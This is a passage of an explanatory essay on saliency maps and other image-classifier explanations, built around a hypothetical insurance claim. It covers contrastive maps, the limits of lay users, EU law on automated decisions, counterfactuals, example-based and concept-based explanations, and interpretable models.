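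Only some methods keep the direction of the influence, so the owner would need to know which one the insurer used.

An owner who sees only the map might argue about the depth of the dent, when washing the car and sending a new photograph would have settled the matter. The brightness of the patch doesn't show what a clean car would have scored. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for methods such as Integrated Gradients, there is no general guarantee that inferring that score from the brightness is better than guessing.

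### "Why this?" and "why this and not that?"

The owner probably wants to know why the insurer blamed old damage rather than hail. A question about why one thing happened rather than another is contrastive. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* cites Miller (2019) for the view that contrastive explanations are closer to the ones people give each other, and that a good explanation depends on who is asking.

The paper sorts the questions a map might answer by whether they name an alternative and by how broad the category is:

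| | One class | A group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why a husky? | Why a dog? |
| An alternative | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Why a car and not a truck? |

Some questions mix the two levels, such as "Why a sports car and not another kind of car?" A viewer who doesn't know which question a map answers can easily misread it. For example, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

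The car photograph shows how much the question matters. Suppose that only two areas contribute to the classifier's scores, and that their contributions simply add up:

| Area | Contribution to "old damage" | Contribution to "hail" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Brown rim | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A map for "old damage" is brightest on the dent, which contributes 3. But the dent contributes more to "hail", so it is a reason to pay the claim. Only the rim explains why "old damage" won. A contrastive map, which shows the differences in the last column, would draw the owner's attention to the rim.

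*Rethinking Saliency Maps* tests contrastive maps with a version of the deletion curve. If a map correctly shows why the network classified a photograph as a sports car and not a convertible, blackening the pixels the map ranks highest should shift probability from "sports car" to "convertible". On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM scored 22.64 and Integrated Gradients scored 13.48. The best method, which combines information from several layers, scored 25.07.

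All the methods scored higher on questions about groups than about single classes, and the paper concludes that group-level explanations are easier to produce. This is plausible because closely related classes share many features. However, each type of question has its own formula, so the scores are not directly comparable. The tests also measure changes in the model's output, not whether anyone understands the maps better. Even a perfect contrastive map would show the car's owner that the rim mattered, but not that its colour did.

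### Why maps serve engineers better

The argument that saliency maps serve engineers better than lay users has three premises:

1. A map shows where the evidence is, but not what it means.
2. Working out what it means takes further queries to the model, many examples and knowledge of the mapping method.
3. Engineers usually have these things, and lay users mostly do not.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a basketball photograph that a network classified as volleyball. When the researchers broke the scores for the two classes down into learned concepts, they found that a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to both. A person looking at the saliency map could see which areas mattered, but not that the network was using features common to both sports.

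For some tasks, a location is enough. If the map of the car photograph highlighted a neighbour's rusty van, the owner could object without knowing which property of the van affected the decision. This works when the highlighted area is obviously irrelevant and the map is faithful. Faithfulness is hard for the owner to check, and in the experiments with planted faults, maps often highlighted a hospital tag that the network ignored.

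People may also guess at what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 online participants and accurate explanations of two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and a decision tree. Participants judged statements that followed from an explanation and statements that went beyond it. They understood scores for each feature's importance better than most other explanations, but were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits. A saliency map is also a set of importance scores, so people may well misread it in the same way, although the study did not test images.

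The lay user need not do the further work, since an engineer at the insurer could find out that the brown colour mattered and put that in the letter. The need for further queries and examples therefore counts against giving people a plain map, but not against giving them an explanation.

Lay users can also make queries if someone builds them a suitable interface. Xuan and colleagues report that interactive explanations improved people's understanding of a university admissions algorithm in an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues. The insurer could let the owner upload more photographs and see the results. But it would have a reason to limit this, because dishonest claimants could use the tool to find a photograph that passes. The owner would also see results for only one car, while the insurer's engineers can examine thousands.

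Training also helps, as it did for the online workers who learned from examples to predict the husky classifier's decisions. But a claimant who receives one map in a letter has no such examples, and would have little reason to study them.

Bhusal and colleagues' experiment with computer-vision students suggests that engineers misread maps too. An engineer's main advantage is access to the model, which makes it possible to test an interpretation. Skill at reading maps matters less. Without that access, an engineer would be in much the same position as the car's owner. A consumer organisation that collected hundreds of refusals could look for patterns that no single claimant can see.

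### What the law requires

European law starts from what the affected person needs to challenge a decision. The main judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

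The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this right exists mainly so that people can give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", even if the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In a case like this one, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

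The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The GDPR also mentions visualisation as one way of informing people, so a map could form part of an explanation. The car owner's map alone would probably not meet the court's standard, because it would not show the owner how the photograph led to the refusal. This is an inference, since the judgment concerned credit data, not photographs.

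An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer should also be able to check the explanation. The expert listed what she would need to do this, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require the company to give her all this. But if a company withholds information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

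These rules cover decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Having an employee sign the letter does not necessarily exempt a company. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a 2023 judgment extended the rules to a credit score from another firm if the company "draws strongly" on it.

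Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers some decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system as the basis for a decision that has significant adverse effects on someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and admission to education. For insurance, the list includes only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a claim for a dented car would probably fall outside it.

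It is unclear when people can first use this right. In July 2026, an amending law postponed parts of the Act. The amended text, set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the article has applied since then. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk, which apply only from 2 December 2027, and it is uncertain whether anyone can successfully invoke it before that date. Systems already in use before the high-risk rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

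### Saying what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explains how different data would have changed the result. For the car's owner, it might be "With a clean rim, the probability of old damage would have been 0.27, and we would have paid." This directly answers the last question in the table and suggests what to do next.

Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study found counterfactuals harder to understand than importance scores, but drew fewer unsupported conclusions from them. A user might wrongly assume that the feature a counterfactual changes is the most important one. In the car example, the rim decides the result, although the dent contributes more to the score for "old damage". Xuan and colleagues also cite a study by Bove and colleagues in which seeing several counterfactuals improved people's understanding and satisfaction.

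Counterfactuals are harder to produce for photographs than for credit data. The smallest change that reverses an image classifier's decision is often speckle too faint to see. A letter saying that slightly different values for 400 pixels would have led to payment could be accurate but useless. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, cite a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues in which people explained misclassified images by altering them. They tended to make larger changes than the minimum, and the edited images looked more like typical members of a class.

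A useful counterfactual for a photograph must describe a change that people can recognise, such as removing the mud. Someone then has to edit the picture, run the classifier again and check that the editing itself did not affect the result. More than one change may be a valid answer. If better light would also have led to payment, an insurer that mentions only the mud has told the truth but left out something the owner could use.

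### Showing similar cases

Another way to explain a label is to show training images with the same label. Ford and Keane tested this with 98 native English speakers and handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, with three examples of the class the model had chosen. Participants judged whether the model was right.

One group saw the examples closest to the digit in question, as measured by the model's internal features. The other group saw examples typical of the chosen class. To find the typical examples, the researchers used LIME and a related method to identify the parts of the digits that mattered most for each class. They then chose the training images that most resembled the class's median image in those parts. When the model was wrong, a typical example made the mismatch easier to see.

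| Measure | Closest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (5 = definitely correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Right judgements about the model | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical examples made people more sceptical of wrong labels without reducing their confidence in right ones. The improvement was modest, and trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group saw examples and none saw saliency maps, so the study does not show that examples are better than maps. The digits were also clean and centred, unlike most photographs. Nguyen and colleagues compared examples with heat maps directly, and their results are somewhat stronger evidence for examples.

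Examples are useful to a claimant who suspects unequal treatment. If the insurer paid for three cars with the same brown rims, the owner has a good argument. But the photographs of those cars belong to other customers, so the insurer may have to withhold them. The insurer could also choose examples that support its decision, and the owner would have no way of knowing.

### Naming the evidence

If location is not enough, the explanation can add names. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine saliency maps with concepts such as a hornbill's "yellow beak". Their method works as follows:

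1. A language model lists visual features that should distinguish each class.
2. A segmentation program looks for those features in photographs of the class. The method drops features that are rare or overlap too little with the object.
3. For each remaining feature, the program averages the network's activations for image segments that show it and subtracts the average for segments that show other features. The result is a direction inside the network.
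4. For a new photograph, the program maps where that direction is active and combines this with layer-wise relevance propagation.
5. It then hides the feature and records the relative fall in the class probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, gives the feature a weight of 0.25.

In a test with 58 people, participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five. They were right 72% of the time with this method, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept methods and 20% for guessing. The method evidently made it easier to connect names with pictures. But the test did not compare it with plain maps, and participants did not judge whether the model was right or predict what it would do.

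The choice of concepts also limits what the method can reveal. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that their explanations leave out spurious features, but this is a serious drawback when the model relies on one. A language model asked for the features of old damage might list rust and faded paint, but not mud or the make of the camera. If the classifier relied on the camera, the explanation might name rust and look reasonable.

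In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) take the concepts from the network instead. They select the five channels that contributed most to a prediction, collect images that represent each one, and ask a language model to describe the common pattern. The language model then relates each pattern to the photograph and writes a summary. Without the language model, experts have to inspect the images, name the concepts and explain their role, which the researchers consider a major obstacle for non-experts.

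For a photograph that the network classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributed 40.62% of the influence to "lizards" and 21.29% to green leaves or stems. The summary is easy to read and shows which properties counted. But its five percentages add up to 100, so they only compare these five channels with each other and leave out all the others. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that lizards accounted for two fifths of the whole decision.

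The language model can also make a doubtful connection sound sensible. One channel represented wooden sticks, but in a picture of a cheeseburger it responded to the French fries. The generated explanation was that fries often come with cheeseburgers and so strengthened the prediction. The network may have learned this association, or the channel may simply respond to long, parallel shapes. The language model only had to produce an explanation that fitted, but an engineer could remove the fries and see whether the score fell.

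The 21 volunteers who rated these texts agreed in 75% of their responses that the summaries helped them understand the prediction. For individual concepts, agreement that the explanation was useful was 92% for the most important concept and between 56% and 58% for the other four. Kůr and colleagues collected these opinions but did not test what the volunteers had understood, and earlier experiments with maps found that satisfaction is a poor predictor of performance.

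### Models that are interpretable by design

All these methods explain models that were not designed to be interpretable. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Xuan and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that an explanation made after the model is built can misrepresent the model, even if the two usually agree.

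An insurer could follow this advice with a short scoring sheet. Suppose rust adds 3 points, several round dents subtract 2, freshly chipped paint subtracts 2, and the insurer refuses any claim with a total above 0. The muddy car gets 3 − 2 = 1, so the insurer refuses the claim. The sheet shows the owner which properties counted, whether each counted for or against the claim, the rule for refusal, and what would change the result. The owner can reply that the brown colour is mud, not rust, so the correct total is −2.

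Some models first detect named concepts, such as rust, and then use them to classify. For photographs, the detector is usually a neural network, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object that this part remains uninterpretable. In their own model, FaCT, the layers are built so that, for any one photograph, a class score is an exact sum of contributions from learned concepts, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The design reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

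An exact sum does not yet answer the car owner's last question. The weights in FaCT depend on the photograph, so a contribution of 4.3% does not mean that the score would fall by 4.3% if the bus were blue. The model can also have 16,384 concepts, all unnamed. In one study, 38 volunteers rated these concepts as much more interpretable than the ordinary channels of a similar network. For concepts in early layers, showing which pixels activated them raised the ratings by about half a point out of five. As with the written summaries, the study measured how understandable people found the concepts, not whether they could use them to dispute a decision.

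Even very simple models can confuse people. In Xuan and colleagues' study, the participants who drew unsupported conclusions were looking at explanations of models that experts regard as transparent. Xuan and colleagues also report that Bell and colleagues found a black box could be just as explainable as interpretable models on public policy problems, possibly because the interpretable models gave people too much information. In Cheng and colleagues' admissions study, showing people how the algorithm worked improved their measured understanding, but they did not feel that they understood it better.

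These findings weaken the claim that an interpretable model explains itself, but not Rudin's point about accuracy. The car's owner might wrongly conclude from the scoring sheet that rust always leads to refusal. In fact, a rusty car with both round dents and freshly chipped paint would score −1, and the insurer would pay. A clearer letter could correct that mistake, and anyone with the sheet could check whether the letter was true.
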